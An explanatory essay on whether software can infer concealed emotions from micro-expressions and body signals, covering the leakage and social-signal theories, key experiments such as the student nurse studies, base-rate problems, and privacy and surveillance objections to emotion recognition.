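# Inferring concealed emotions from micro-expressions and body signals, and the surveillance risks

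## What it means to infer a concealed emotion

A concealed emotion is one that a person feels but tries not to show. In the 1960s two researchers studying films of psychotherapy sessions noticed expressions that crossed a patient's face and vanished within a fifth of a second. Some psychologists have held ever since that such expressions reveal hidden feelings. Engineers now write software that searches video for them, sometimes adding body measurements such as pulse or sweating. Security agencies have paid for some of this work, and employers are interested too. Scientists dispute whether the method works, and there is a separate dispute over whether anyone should use it, especially on people who do not know about it.

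In a hypothetical border check, an officer asks a traveller why she has come, and she smiles and says she is visiting a friend. A camera on the desk films her. Software detects a movement of her inner eyebrows that lasted a third of a second, estimates from tiny colour changes in her skin that her pulse is fast, and displays the word "fear" on the officer's screen. The officer takes her aside for more questions.

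The traveller is invented, but the US government has worked on such systems. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Experimental Testing of Project Hostile Intent Technology* (2008) describes research into whether technology could help human screeners judge behaviour. According to Popular Science (2011), a later project, Future Attribute Screening Technology, measured heart rate, breathing, blinking, eye movements, body heat and voice changes to pick out people with "mal-intent".

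### Feeling, display, lie and intention

The camera recorded a display, which was a movement of the traveller's face and a change in her body. The word on the officer's screen names a feeling. The officer wants to know whether she is lying and, ultimately, whether she intends any harm. Display, feeling, deception and intent are four different things, and each step from one to the next needs its own evidence.

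Take the step from display to feeling. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, call this a reverse inference, because it runs backwards from a visible effect to a presumed cause. What the officer needs is p(fear | raised brow), the probability that someone is afraid given that her brow went up. That is a different quantity from p(raised brow | fear). Frightened people might raise their brows nearly every time, and the movement would still be poor evidence of fear if puzzled or surprised people did it just as often. Barrett and colleagues therefore set four conditions:

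- reliability: the movement turns up in most episodes of the emotion;
- specificity: it seldom turns up otherwise;
- generalisability: the link holds across situations and cultures;
- validity: the person really is in the state in question. This is hard to establish, since every measure of emotion, including simply asking people, rests on somebody's judgement.

People's expressions can differ from their feelings even when they aren't hiding anything. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* (Burgoon, 2018) describes a 1997 experiment in which participants watched the scene from *The Shining* where Jack Nicholson, carrying an axe, closes in on his wife. Fourteen viewers reported only disgust, and just one of them made the facial movements that textbooks assign to it. Eleven reported surprise, and none of them made the movements for surprise. Both viewers who reported fear made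 the movements for fear. The groups are too small for the exact proportions to mean much, but the mismatch is large. Smiles are also hard to interpret. Burgoon cites another experiment in which people smiled at a frustrating task as well as at a delightful one.

Context can reverse how people read a face. *Context Reconsidered* reproduces a close-up of a woman's face that takes on a new meaning once the reader learns that she is Serena Williams, triumphant just after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

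If the traveller really is afraid, the next step is to infer whether she is lying. *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* (Matsumoto and Hwang, 2018) gives the most favourable evidence for this step, from an experiment that put people in a situation close to hers. Matsumoto and Hwang told 40 of their 77 participants, chosen at random, that they would later take a $100 cheque and must hide the plan. The other 37 would only look at the cheque. Each participant then faced a uniformed interviewer at a mock checkpoint, who asked seven questions in about two minutes. Participants whom the interviewer disbelieved lost a bonus and had to stay an extra hour to fill in a questionnaire.

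Two coders, who did not know which participants were lying, scored the faces. On the three questions that the would-be thieves had to answer with a lie, 19 of 40 liars showed at least one negative expression lasting half a second or less, compared with 3 of the 36 truth-tellers in the analysis. The difference is real, but Matsumoto and Hwang call the study exploratory and ask for a larger replication. When they counted negative expressions lasting up to six seconds, 15 of the truth-tellers had shown at least one, and they point out that honest people also dislike having their intentions questioned.

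About half of these participants were lying, so the figures would look different outside the laboratory, where liars may be rarer. Suppose the same rates held at a border where one traveller in a hundred lies. Out of 10,000 travellers, about 48 of the 100 liars would show a brief negative expression, and so would 825 of the 9,900 truth-tellers. If an officer took aside everyone who showed one, roughly one in eighteen of them would be lying. The share of people in a group who have the property a test looks for, here lying, is called the base rate. When it is low, most of the people flagged by even a fairly good test can be people without that property.

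Liars also do not always feel bad. Burgoon lists relief, enjoyment and "duping delight" (the pleasure of getting away with a lie) among the feelings that lying can produce. If little is at stake, a liar may feel nothing in particular.

The last step is to infer intention from a lie. In the mock checkpoint the two coincided by design, because the only thing anyone had to lie about was the plan to take the cheque. A real traveller may lie about an affair or undeclared cash, and someone who does intend harm may not have to lie if nobody asks the right question. Privacy SOS, a civil-liberties site, quotes a 2008 press report on the Homeland Security work that described the goal as telling apart "a rushed, stressed and sweaty passenger, and a terrorist". Both may sweat, so a sensor that measures sweat may not distinguish them.

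### Hiding a feeling

People can hide a feeling by suppressing it or masking it. In suppression, a person holds back the display. Burgoon separates minimising, which weakens an expression, from neutralising, which removes it. In masking, the person covers one emotion with a show of another, as the traveller does if her smile hides fear. Masking is harder because, as *The role of emotion-related individual differences in enjoyment and masking smile judgment* explains, the person has to work the muscles of the smile while holding still the muscles of the felt emotion. On the leakage account, the person sometimes fails for an instant to hold those muscles still. On the rival social-signal account, facial movements serve social purposes and were never readouts of feeling.

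Most concealment is ordinary, as when parents put on a calm face for small children or shop staff smile at rude customers. People are bad at seeing through it. *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)* (LaPalme, Barsade and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier findings that observers notice a false expression about 59% of the time and name the underlying emotion less than 20% of the time, even when the person is a close friend. A machine that could do much better would have an ability that people mostly lack, which explains much of the interest and the alarm.

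The argument centres on micro-expressions, which are brief facial movements. Researchers time an expression from its onset, the video frame where the movement starts, through its apex, where it is strongest, to its offset, where it ends. An ordinary expression, or macro-expression, usually lasts between half a second and four seconds. Older work counted only movements of a fifth of a second or less as micro-expressions. Matsumoto and Hwang argue that nobody had measured where the limit should lie, and that half a second makes more sense because unconcealed expressions are rarely shorter. Most researchers now use the half-second limit. The choice of limit affects the results, since under the old one only one participant in Matsumoto and Hwang's experiment showed a negative micro-expression.

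Both limits concern only duration, so a short movement counts as a micro-expression whether or not the person was hiding anything. Matsumoto and Hwang decline to say whether the micro-expressions they counted were involuntary. The idea that micro-expressions reveal concealed emotions is a hypothesis, although many writers include it in the definition.

### Action units and basic emotions

To study faces at this level, researchers need a way to write down what moved. The standard one is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides visible facial movement into numbered action units, each corresponding to one muscle or a small group of muscles. Three of them cover much of the traveller's face:

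- Action unit 1 raises the inner corners of the eyebrows.
- Action unit 4 lowers the brows and draws them together.
- Action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, as in a smile.

FACS coders record only facial movements. Action unit 4, for example, is a lowered brow, and the person may be angry or may just be concentrating. Emotions are assigned in a separate step, which matches them to combinations of action units. In one common scheme, action units 6 (raised cheeks) and 12 together stand for happiness, while fear requires seven units. Action unit 1 belongs to the combinations for fear, sadness and surprise, so the traveller's brow movement would not justify the label "fear" even if the scheme were right. Matsumoto and Hwang's coders used Emotion FACS, a shortened version that goes straight from movements to emotion labels, but their "fear" label still describes a facial display rather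 than a feeling.

The labels come mostly from the theory of basic emotions, which Ekman did much to establish. It holds that a few emotions each have a typical facial expression that people share across cultures. The usual six are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, though some researchers add contempt. Defenders of the theory accept that expressions vary around the typical form, and they attribute larger departures to factors such as cultural rules about what one may show. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on the six and found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but also express anger in many other ways and scowl for reasons unrelated to anger.

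### Valence, arousal and body signals

A feeling can be described more coarsely by its valence and arousal, without naming an emotion. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person is, from drowsy to agitated. Fear and excitement are both high in arousal but differ in valence, so a measurement of arousal alone cannot distinguish a frightened traveller from an excited one. Fear and anger are close on both, so a frightened traveller would still be hard to distinguish from an angry one even if both were measured.

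The distinction matters most for signals from the body. The builders of *MMME (2025)*, a dataset that combines micro-expressions with physiological recordings, name the main ones, and the Homeland Security project adds a few more:

- Heart rate is the number of beats per minute, and heart rate variability is the variation in time between successive beats.
- Electrodermal activity is the change in the skin's electrical conductance that sweating causes.
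- Respiration is the rate and pattern of breathing.
- Electroencephalography records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp.
- Skin temperature, blinking and the pitch of the voice also change under stress, and a sensor can pick them up from a distance.

None of these has a known one-to-one link with a named emotion. Barrett and colleagues note, for example, that blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and that it also rises in other emotions. Burgoon adds that a person may be aroused without feeling any emotion. The traveller's pulse may be fast because she ran from the gate.

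### What makes an inference covert

An inference is covert when someone draws it without the person's knowledge or agreement. For most of the history of emotion measurement, this was hard because the equipment had to touch the body. Some new devices still have to. *This sticker reads emotions (even the ones you try to hide)* (DeGeurin, 2025) describes a stretchy patch from Penn State University, about the size of a plaster, whose makers believe it can detect emotions the wearer is trying to hide. The wearer knows the patch is there and can peel it off.

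Because a camera needs no contact, it removes the moment when a person would normally find out and could say no. Even people who are told may be unable to refuse. An airport might put up a sign about emotion analysis, but a traveller could refuse only by giving up the trip. Employees can be in the same position. A worker might read in a staff handbook that her laptop camera scores her mood and still have no practical way to turn it off. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that, going by patent records, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are among the companies interested in data on how people feel at work. A patent is only a sign of interest, and a company may never build what it describes.

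### Where people disagree

Much of the debate is confused because people are answering different questions. The most basic question is whether a hidden emotion shows at all. *MMME* starts from Ekman's view that suppressed emotions may appear as brief facial movements. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* is much more doubtful, and traces the idea's standing in lie detection to an after-the-fact explanation of a single well-known study of nursing students.

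Even if hidden feelings do show, a machine may not be able to read them. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* gives some reason for optimism. Its analysis of 45,231 videos of people reacting found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish different emotional experiences. But a filmed reaction is easier to read than a feeling somebody is trying to hide. Whether machines can read emotions in general is also unsettled. In *Can AI Really Read Human Emotions?* (INDIA New England News, 30 November 2026), a Northeastern University researcher argues that facial expressions tell only part of the story.

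People also disagree about whether these methods work in the field. Good results from laboratory volunteers do not settle the question, because in the field the light is poor, people turn their heads, and nearly everyone being screened is telling the truth.

Even if a system can infer concealed emotions accurately, that doesn't settle whether anyone should use it. If the officer's screen wrongly shows that a traveller is afraid, she may lose an hour or miss her connection. If she is afraid, the officer has learned something she chose to keep to herself, perhaps that she fears the friend she has come to see. A more accurate system would cause fewer mistaken delays but reveal more feelings that people chose to hide.

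## Two accounts of what a brief facial movement reveals

Ernest Haggard and Kenneth Isaacs were studying how therapist and patient communicate without words, not looking for hidden emotions, when they noticed vanishing expressions in films of psychotherapy. Matsumoto and Hwang reproduce their description of running the films silently, backwards and forwards, and sometimes one frame at a time. Now and then a patient's face changed completely within three to five frames, for example from a smile to a grimace and back to a smile. At 24 frames per second, such a change takes between an eighth and a fifth of a second, and neither man could see it at normal speed.

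Haggard and Isaacs published their findings in 1966 and named the changes "micromomentary expressions". They compared each expression with what the patient was saying at the time, and suspected a concealed thought or feeling when the two did not match. Both sides in the present dispute accept that faces sometimes change this quickly, but they disagree about what the change means.

### The case for leakage

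The idea behind the leakage account predates the films. Charles Darwin suggested in 1872 that when people deliberately hold back a habitual expression, the muscles they control least well may still move. He added that holding back one movement can require other slight movements, which are also expressive. In *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, Ekman and Friesen (1969) quote this passage, point out that Darwin never clearly said which movements escape control, and set out to identify them.

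They began by separating leakage from deception clues. Leakage gives away the information a person is withholding, while a deception clue shows only that the person is withholding something. A brief look of fear on the face of the traveller at the border would be leakage. A smile that lasts too long would be a deception clue, and the officer still wouldn't know what she was feeling.

Ekman and Friesen then argued that people learn to manage their faces closely and neglect the rest of their bodies, because others watch and comment on faces but say much less about hands and almost nothing about feet. This control should make the face a poor guide to the truth, except that facial muscles are very fast and an expression can begin before the person is aware of it. They concluded that the face "is equipped to lie the most and leak the most". Its longer, obvious expressions would mostly support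 the lie, and the very brief ones would contradict it.

Ekman and Friesen expected some of these brief expressions to be complete but last a fraction of the usual time. Others would be fragments, left when a person senses an expression starting and stops it, which Ekman calls "squelched" expressions. They guessed that people who deceive themselves would show more of the complete ones and people who deceive others would show more fragments. This matters to anyone building a detector, because they also thought a fragment could be too incomplete to show which emotion it came from.

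Ekman's *Telling Lies* (1992) illustrates the theory with a psychiatric patient, Mary. She told her doctor on film that she no longer felt depressed and asked for a weekend at home. Later she confessed that she had been planning to kill herself there. In slow motion, Ekman and Friesen saw a complete expression of sadness, which a smile covered almost at once. Untrained people who watched excerpts at normal speed thought Mary felt good. They saw the sadness only in slow motion, whereas experienced clinicians saw it at normal speed. The case is striking, partly because Mary confirmed how she had felt, but one patient can't show how often people with nothing to hide show the same brief expression.

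*Telling Lies* also describes a slower way that faces reveal concealed feelings, which would apply to the traveller's eyebrows. Ekman and his colleagues asked people to move each of their facial muscles on purpose. Fewer than 15 percent could raise the inner corners of their eyebrows, a movement Ekman links to sadness and distress. Fewer than 10 percent could raise their brows and pull them together, which he links to fear. He reasoned that people who cannot move a muscle deliberately will also struggle to stop it moving when they feel the emotion. He calls this an untested hypothesis. He also warns that a few people, including Woody Allen, raise their inner eyebrows just to stress a word.

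The usual explanation for leakage is anatomical. Matsumoto and Hwang write that one area of the brain controls voluntary facial movements and another controls spontaneous ones. In their account, when people try to hide an emotion they feel, both areas become active and compete over the face, and the emotion may show for a moment before the person regains control. This makes leakage plausible but doesn't establish it, because the same competition could just as well produce a weaker expression, a stiff face or nothing visible. Matsumoto and Hwang also point out that the two kinds of movement aren't sharply distinct, because people practise ordinary expressions so thoroughly while growing up that they make them without noticing.

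### The student nurses

Much of the argument concerns one set of recordings from the early 1970s. Ekman and Friesen's first evidence came from 120 filmed interviews with psychiatric patients, but they could be certain of deception in only three. In one of these, a patient recovering from a psychosis denied that she was still disturbed. Of the observers who saw only her face, 70 percent ticked "cheerful" on a list of adjectives and 18 percent ticked "tense". Among those who saw only her body, 11 percent ticked "cheerful" and 68 percent "tense". Ekman and Friesen admitted that these comparisons did not test the part of their theory about very brief expressions. They therefore created a situation in which they knew exactly what a person was hiding.

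Ekman and Friesen (1974) describe an early round of the experiment, and *Smiles When Lying* (Ekman, Friesen and O'Sullivan, 1988) gives the fuller account. The dean of a nursing school invited new students to join a study of communication skill, and all of them volunteered. The researchers told the students that nurses must hide fear, distress and disgust to keep the cooperation of patients and families, and that successful nurses had done well on the task. The students therefore believed that their performance was relevant to their future careers.

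Each student sat facing a screen and an interviewer, who could not see the film. In the honest session, the student watched a pleasant nature film and described her feelings frankly. In the deceptive session, she watched a film of amputations and burns and had to convince the interviewer that she was enjoying another pleasant film. The interviewer asked about her feelings during the film and for two or three minutes afterwards. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* reports that the questions in the deceptive session included "Are you telling me the truth?" and "Do you think I believe you?" A hidden camera filmed the student's face, but she knew only about a sound recording.

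The films had the intended effect. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their happiness at 7.16 on average in the honest session and at zero in the deceptive one. Fear, disgust, sadness and pain each averaged between 4 and 5 in the deceptive session and zero in the honest one. Five of the 21 students in the 1974 account could not keep up the lie and confessed during the experiment, as did ten of the 47 in the 1988 account.

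Ekman and Friesen showed the recordings to untrained observers, who judged whether each student was being honest. Some observers saw only the face and others only the body. Only those who saw the body did better than chance. Ekman, Friesen and Klaus Scherer report in *Body Movement and Voice Pitch in Deceptive Interaction* (1976) that 16 of the students made fewer illustrative hand gestures and spoke at a higher pitch when they lied. A later thesis, *Detecting Deceptive Communication From Verbal, Visual and Paralinguistic Cues*, replicated the observers' result for lies about feelings but not for lies about facts.

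The failure of the observers who saw the face seems to count against the idea that faces leak concealed emotions. Ekman and Friesen answered that the clues were there but untrained people had missed them. According to *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, they had four experienced facial analysts judge the same faces and reported that the analysts were right most of the time. Miles Patterson, Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli, who wrote the paper, object that nobody named the analysts, described their procedure, criteria or detailed results, or confirmed that they were unaware which interviews were deceptive. If that description is right, the analysts' judgments add very little to the evidence for leakage.

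The same critics call micro-expressions a *post hoc* explanation of the nurse results. This charge is weaker, because Ekman and Friesen had already written in 1969, while the laboratory work was still in progress, that untrained observers would usually miss such displays. But chance-level guessing cannot confirm that prediction, because observers would do equally badly if the faces showed nothing. Both sides cite the study when they argue about micro-expressions, yet Ekman reports in *Telling Lies* that he and his colleagues found "few micro expressions" among the student nurses. Squelched expressions were much more common.

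Ekman and colleagues measured the faces of 31 students in detail and found the useful differences in their smiles. Smiles that involved the muscle around the eye, with no trace of a negative emotion, fell from 2.49 a minute in the honest interviews to 1.57 in the deceptive ones. Masking smiles, which contained traces of disgust, fear, sadness, contempt or anger, rose from 0.80 to 1.18 a minute. The total amount of smiling hardly changed. The students almost never showed negative expressions without a smile, even while watching burns and amputations.

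This is reasonable evidence that some sign of a hidden feeling can reach the face. It is not evidence about micro-expressions, because the researchers recorded which muscles moved but did not analyse how long the movements lasted. At least one of the two smile measures changed in the expected direction for 13 students, while the measures changed in the opposite direction for two and 16 could not be classified. Those 13 students did not report stronger feelings than the unclassified ones, which is odd if their smiles revealed what they felt. The researchers also acknowledge that the honest interview always came first, and that traces of fear could have come from the film or from the fear of being caught.

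### The case for social signals

Fridlund began to develop the rival account, which he called the "behavioural ecology view", in the early 1990s. He took the idea from biologists, who had come to see animal displays as flexible signals rather than automatic outbursts. An animal that kept giving away information to its own disadvantage would not survive for long. Fridlund argued that people likewise use their faces to influence others, and that observers use those faces to predict what a person will do next.

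On this view, people scowl to get someone else to give way, whether or not they are angry, and pout to get comfort. If a friend frowns when asked about a film, she is commenting on the film, and her frown need not reflect an inner state. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* cites research in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, where people understood the supposedly universal face of fear as a threat.

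On this account, a very brief expression appears when somebody has two conflicting aims. For example, parents scolding a child who has got into the cookie jar may glare to make their point, but a smile flickers across their faces because they also approve of the child's cleverness and are half inclined to show it. Animals show similar behaviour when two courses of action conflict. A bird at the edge of its territory that might either charge an intruder or stay put will sometimes preen itself or peck at the ground.

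Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli interpret the student nurses' behavior this way too. The students wanted to become nurses, so they had to look reassuring and empathic, but also composed, because a good nurse conceals discomfort from patients. The three researchers argue that if the four analysts really saw micro-expressions, they saw the conflict between these two performances.

The experiment can't distinguish between the two readings. Every student in the deceptive session both felt bad and faced conflicting demands, so a trace of disgust in a student's smile could come from either. To tell which, researchers would need students who felt disgust but had nobody to reassure, or students who faced the same conflicting demands while watching something harmless.

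The evolutionary argument is weaker than it sounds. Habitually revealing one's intentions to rivals would be harmful, but an occasional flash that almost nobody notices would do little harm. The critics also call the idea of leaked emotion "unverified and probably unverifiable". This is a serious objection, but it also applies to their own explanation, because a conflict between two aims is no easier to observe than a hidden feeling, and it is tempting to assume there was one after seeing the face.

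### How closely faces follow feelings

A micro-expression is supposed to be a shortened version of an ordinary expression, so its meaning depends on what ordinary expressions reveal. Barrett and colleagues' 2019 review, which is mainly about ordinary expressions, concludes that the way people express anger, fear and the other basic emotions varies substantially across cultures and situations, and even among people in the same situation. Expressions and emotions are linked, but too loosely for an observer to infer the emotion from the face with confidence.

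*Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* describes a more recent meta-analysis that found modest to low agreement between coded expressions and people's own reports of emotion. It also describes an experiment in which participants walked down a corridor to a laboratory. While they were inside, the researchers moved the walls, so that the same door now opened into a small bright green room with a red office chair. Almost all the participants said they had been surprised when they left and that their faces had shown it, but only 5 percent had made the textbook surprised face.

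These findings are a problem for software that infers a specific emotion from a brief facial movement. If a full scowl is weak evidence of anger, a scowl lasting a third of a second is not obviously better evidence. Supporters of leakage could reply that people constantly adjust their expressions to social rules, as Ekman and Friesen held, which would explain much of the mismatch between expression and feeling. A micro-expression might then match the feeling better than an ordinary expression does, because it appears where that control fails. This could be true, but research on ordinary expressions cannot establish it.

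The findings do not prove the social-signal account either. Scowling is still weakly linked to anger. That link fits Fridlund's view, since angry people often want others to back down, but it also fits a theory in which faces express emotion imperfectly.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*, Matsumoto and Wilson (2023) defend the leakage account against Patterson and colleagues. Matsumoto and Wilson both work for Humintell, a company that sells training in reading faces, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Their main target is a 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, which covered 158 possible cues to lying and which sceptics often cite. Matsumoto and Wilson rightly point out that the meta-analysis cannot count as evidence against micro-expressions, because no peer-reviewed study had tested them in deception when it appeared.

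They also argue that most of the studies in the meta-analysis involved trivial lies and that DePaulo and colleagues looked at cues one at a time. Combinations of cues do better, identifying lies with nearly 68 percent accuracy in a 2014 meta-analysis by Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond that they cite. But they acknowledge in a footnote that Hartwig and Bond found no effect from the kind of contextual differences they complain about, such as how much was at stake. In another footnote, they concede that adding cues always makes a statistical model fit its own data better, so the results may not carry over to new people. Even if the results do carry over, success with a mixture of face, voice and gesture is little evidence of how much a brief facial movement contributes. *Face, voice, and body in detecting deceit* (Ekman, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 1991) has the same limitation, because it returned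 to the student nurses and added voice and body measures to the smiles.

### Six propositions about lies, and which ones hidden feelings need

Much of this exchange concerns lying, but a system could fail to detect lies and still identify feelings correctly. Burgoon lists six propositions that must all hold for micro-expressions to expose liars. The table gives her answer on each and shows which ones a claim about hidden feelings would also depend on.

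| Proposition | Burgoon's answer | Needed to infer a hidden feeling? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying produces negative emotions | Sometimes; liars may also feel pleased, or nothing in particular | No, the feeling can have any cause |
| These emotions have outward expressions, including micro-expressions | Only loosely; one feeling can go with many expressions, and one expression with many feelings | Yes, for whatever feeling the person is hiding |
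| People cannot control micro-expressions | Some movements resist control, but they tend to be partial or to last longer | Yes, for at least some people some of the time |
| Micro-expressions are reliable and valid signs of deception | No; honest people show some of them too | No, but they must be reliable and valid signs of the hidden feeling |
| They occur often enough to detect | No, they are rare | Yes, for any practical use |
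| Once detected, they distinguish truth from lies | Recent results are not encouraging | No |

On control, she draws on a mock-crime experiment by Carolyn Hurley and Mark Frank, who told liars to keep their eyebrows and the corners of their lips still during questioning. The liars could not do so completely. This supports Darwin's idea that some movement escapes, but not the idea that it appears as a complete, very short expression. On reliability, Burgoon cites a test in which guilty participants showed less contempt and more intense smiles than innocent ones, the reverse of what one would expect.

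Burgoon proposes that liars under pressure tend to freeze because they try too hard to suppress signs of discomfort, so their faces and bodies move less than those of honest people. If so, software that searches for brief extra movements is searching for the wrong thing. But the theory is about lying, and a frozen face would not show which feeling a person was hiding.

The claim about hidden feelings needs fewer of the six propositions, but it isn't easier to satisfy in every respect. A lie detector needs only some measurable difference between liars and honest people. It could lump fear, disgust and contempt together as "negative", as Matsumoto and Hwang did in their checkpoint experiment, and still be useful. A machine that displays the word "fear" has to distinguish fear from the alternatives and show that the traveller was hiding it.

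### Where the predictions differ

On the leakage account, micro-expressions should be more common when people suppress a strong feeling than when they have nothing to suppress, though they need not be common overall. Ekman allows that some people conceal their feelings perfectly, so the absence of a micro-expression doesn't prove that a person is concealing nothing. On the social-signal account, the strength of the feeling matters less than whether the person has conflicting aims. Somebody who feels very little but must be stern and friendly at once should still show brief, contradictory movements. Counting micro-expressions can show whether they are useful, but a low count alone would refute neither account.

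A more direct test is whether the movement matches the feeling the person later reports. If faces leak emotions, a nurse who felt disgust should briefly show disgust, and one who felt fear should show fear. If faces are social tools, the movement should depend on what she was trying to get the interviewer to do, and match her feeling only by coincidence. The test relies on self-report, which is far from perfect. Matsumoto and Hwang note that some emotional states may be unconscious. They also wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet published an experiment that both timed such expressions and showed that they were signs of concealed emotion.

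The audience should matter on both accounts, but for different reasons. According to Ekman and Friesen, people learn rules about which emotions they may show to whom, so a stricter audience gives them more to suppress and more chances to leak. Fridlund, Crivelli and Patterson would expect a different audience to change the message as well. To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to change the listener while keeping the film and the instruction to hide the same, and then change the film while keeping the same listener. The emotion in the brief movement should depend mainly on the film if faces leak, and mainly on the listener if they are social tools. Comparing people who are alone with people who are being watched wouldn't be enough. Even a flash of disgust from someone sitting alone might not rule out the social-signal account, because its supporters hold that people who are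 alone often make faces at an imagined audience.

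## The privacy and manipulation objections, and the case for permitted uses

The dispute over leakage might one day end with a machine that works. Alexandra Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, starts from that possibility in her doctoral thesis, *Emotional privacy* (2026). She imagines a system that reads feelings without error, in every culture and in real time, and asks what people would lose if others used it on them. Nobody has built such a system, but imagining one removes the objections about mistakes and leaves only the objections to having one's feelings read.

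Companies that sell emotion recognition often say that it would benefit people. In the book chapter *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026), Prégent names iMotions, Smart Eye, MorphCast and Kopernica among the firms that promise more transparency and honesty about feelings. Their customers have narrower aims. According to Universiteit Leiden's *AI and emotion recognition* (2025), a personnel department may want to know how trustworthy someone is, and a security company may want to identify people before they become aggressive.

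### What people use concealment for

Many of Prégent's examples are from everyday life. In one, a person who is still irritated apologises because she knows she was wrong and means to get over her irritation. In another, a teacher hides frustration from a struggling student. In both cases the display does some good that showing the feeling would undo, and Prégent thinks it is a mistake to call this deception. An apology commits the speaker to a position before her feelings match it. If a screen labelled her "irritated", the other person might reject an apology that she intended to honour.

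Concealment also protects people from those who have power over them. A worker who is furious with her manager may keep her job by keeping her face still. A woman with a violent partner may stay safe by not showing that she plans to leave, and a dissenter at a compulsory political rally can clap with everyone else. If the manager, the partner or the official could read their feelings, these people would lose a protection that matters more than courtesy. Dissent would suffer especially, because a government that could detect disloyal feelings could act before anyone said or did anything. People in such danger provide the strongest case for a right to conceal emotions, but none of Prégent's three main scenarios concerns them.

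The right Prégent defends is limited. People often reveal their feelings by blushing or sighing, and a perceptive friend who notices has done nothing wrong. Prégent says that someone violates the right only by defeating a person's "expressive ability", so that nothing the person does with her face, voice or manner can affect what others learn about her feelings. Even then, weightier interests can override the right.

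### Being seen and being interpreted

An obvious reply to the privacy objection is that people read each other's faces all day and nobody calls it a violation. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg argued similarly in 2007 that he could find no morally relevant difference between a security camera recording a street and a person watching it from a window. He later extended the argument to devices that read the brain. Annabelle Lever and Benjamin Goold replied that the state has coercive power and can store what it records, but Ryberg was not persuaded that this made the cameras a violation of anyone's privacy.

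Prégent replies that using a machine to read emotions would be a different practice. A human observer guesses from context, and can ask a question and change her mind. The person she is watching can influence the guess. A perfect machine would produce a reading whatever that person did. Prégent compares this to the shift from mobile phones to smartphones, where small improvements eventually produced a different kind of device.

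The comparison is reasonable, but she assumes "by definition" that a fully functional system has already crossed the threshold, which Ryberg would dispute. A simpler and perhaps better answer is that nobody at a window can see a stranger's pulse or catch a movement that lasts a fifth of a second. People who go out in public accept the kind of attention other people can give them, but it doesn't follow that they accept being measured.

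Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes a February 2020 conference in Liverpool on government purchasing, where 24 discreetly placed cameras followed visitors around the exhibition. Software checked their facial muscles five to ten times a second for signs of "happiness" and "engagement". The visitors knew that other people in the hall could see them, but agreeing to that is different from agreeing to let a company score their reactions, because the scoring produces information nobody in the hall had before.

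Companies that scan crowds usually answer that the data are anonymous. VSBLTY, which sells smart cameras to retailers, told Scientific American that it keeps no facial images or other data that could identify anyone. Anonymity addresses one worry about scanning crowds, but it doesn't help a traveller at a border desk, because the officer has her passport.

### Harm from mistakes and harm from accuracy

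A wrong reading can do serious harm even without software. A Texas court sentenced Melissa Lucio to death in 2008. According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Texas Ranger had testified that her lowered head and averted eyes showed guilt. Barrett and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can determine feelings or guilt from a face helped stop the execution in 2022, but an appeal court refused to overturn the verdict in 2026.

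Such a reading is also very hard to rebut. A shopper wrongly accused of theft can produce a receipt, but if an officer tells the traveller that she is hiding fear, she can only say that she isn't afraid, which is what she would say if she were hiding it. If the accusation upsets her, she looks more suspicious. Users of an ordinary emotion detector can at least check it against what people say they feel, but a detector of *concealed* emotion gives them a reason to disregard those statements.

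Mistakes also affect some people more than others. Lauren Rhue of the University of Maryland ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services. Scientific American reports that Face++ labelled Black players angry twice as often as white players. When an expression was ambiguous, Microsoft's service labelled Black players contemptuous three times as often. Rhue tested visible expressions, so her results aren't direct evidence about hidden feelings. But software that infers hidden feelings could acquire the same bias if it were trained on the same kind of human judgments.

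A perfect system would not misread Black players more often, so Rhue's complaint would no longer apply. It would also infer feelings from faces correctly, which would answer Barrett's main complaint. Prégent suggests that a system could do this by learning each person's patterns, even if Barrett is right that emotions have no fixed signature.

If the software became reliable, the privacy complaints would remain and probably grow. Ekman, whose theory much of the industry relies on, now calls emotion recognition a serious threat to privacy and wants heavy regulation. He could hold that view however well the software worked. Ryberg could still ask what exactly was wrong. People who had opposed the technology only because it was unreliable would have the least left to object to. Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) says that unreliability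 is largely why the European AI Act restricts some uses.

In practice, the same system can cause both kinds of harm. One that was right seven times in ten would expose the feelings of most of the people it read and wrongly accuse many of the rest.

### The surgeon

Prégent's surgeon scenario is about harm from a correct reading. In the thesis, Marie, a senior surgeon known for her composure, is in a bitter custody dispute and has sought counselling. After another bad morning, she arrives at the hospital glad to have operations to think about. A pad connected to the hospital's emotion monitors displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed." The system temporarily locks her authority to sign orders before surgery, and a coordinator books her a "well-being debrief". Nurses and doctors look up in surprise. In Universiteit Leiden's version, her employer stops her from operating and she has to explain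 her divorce to defend her ability to work.

The monitor correctly detected Marie's distress. Prégent objects that Marie had kept her life as a surgeon apart from her life as a divorcing parent, and the monitor brought the two together in front of her colleagues. Her colleagues may now see her calm as an act and trust it less than they trust the monitor.

The hospital's policy also assumes that distress makes surgeons less fit to operate, but fitness depends on how well they perform, which even a perfect emotion reader would not measure. If people like Marie work as well when they are upset, the monitor could be right about every surgeon's feelings and still be useless for deciding who should operate. Part of what goes wrong in her hospital is therefore a mistake in the policy, which the hospital could look for by comparing how surgeons perform on days when the monitor flags them and days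 when it doesn't.

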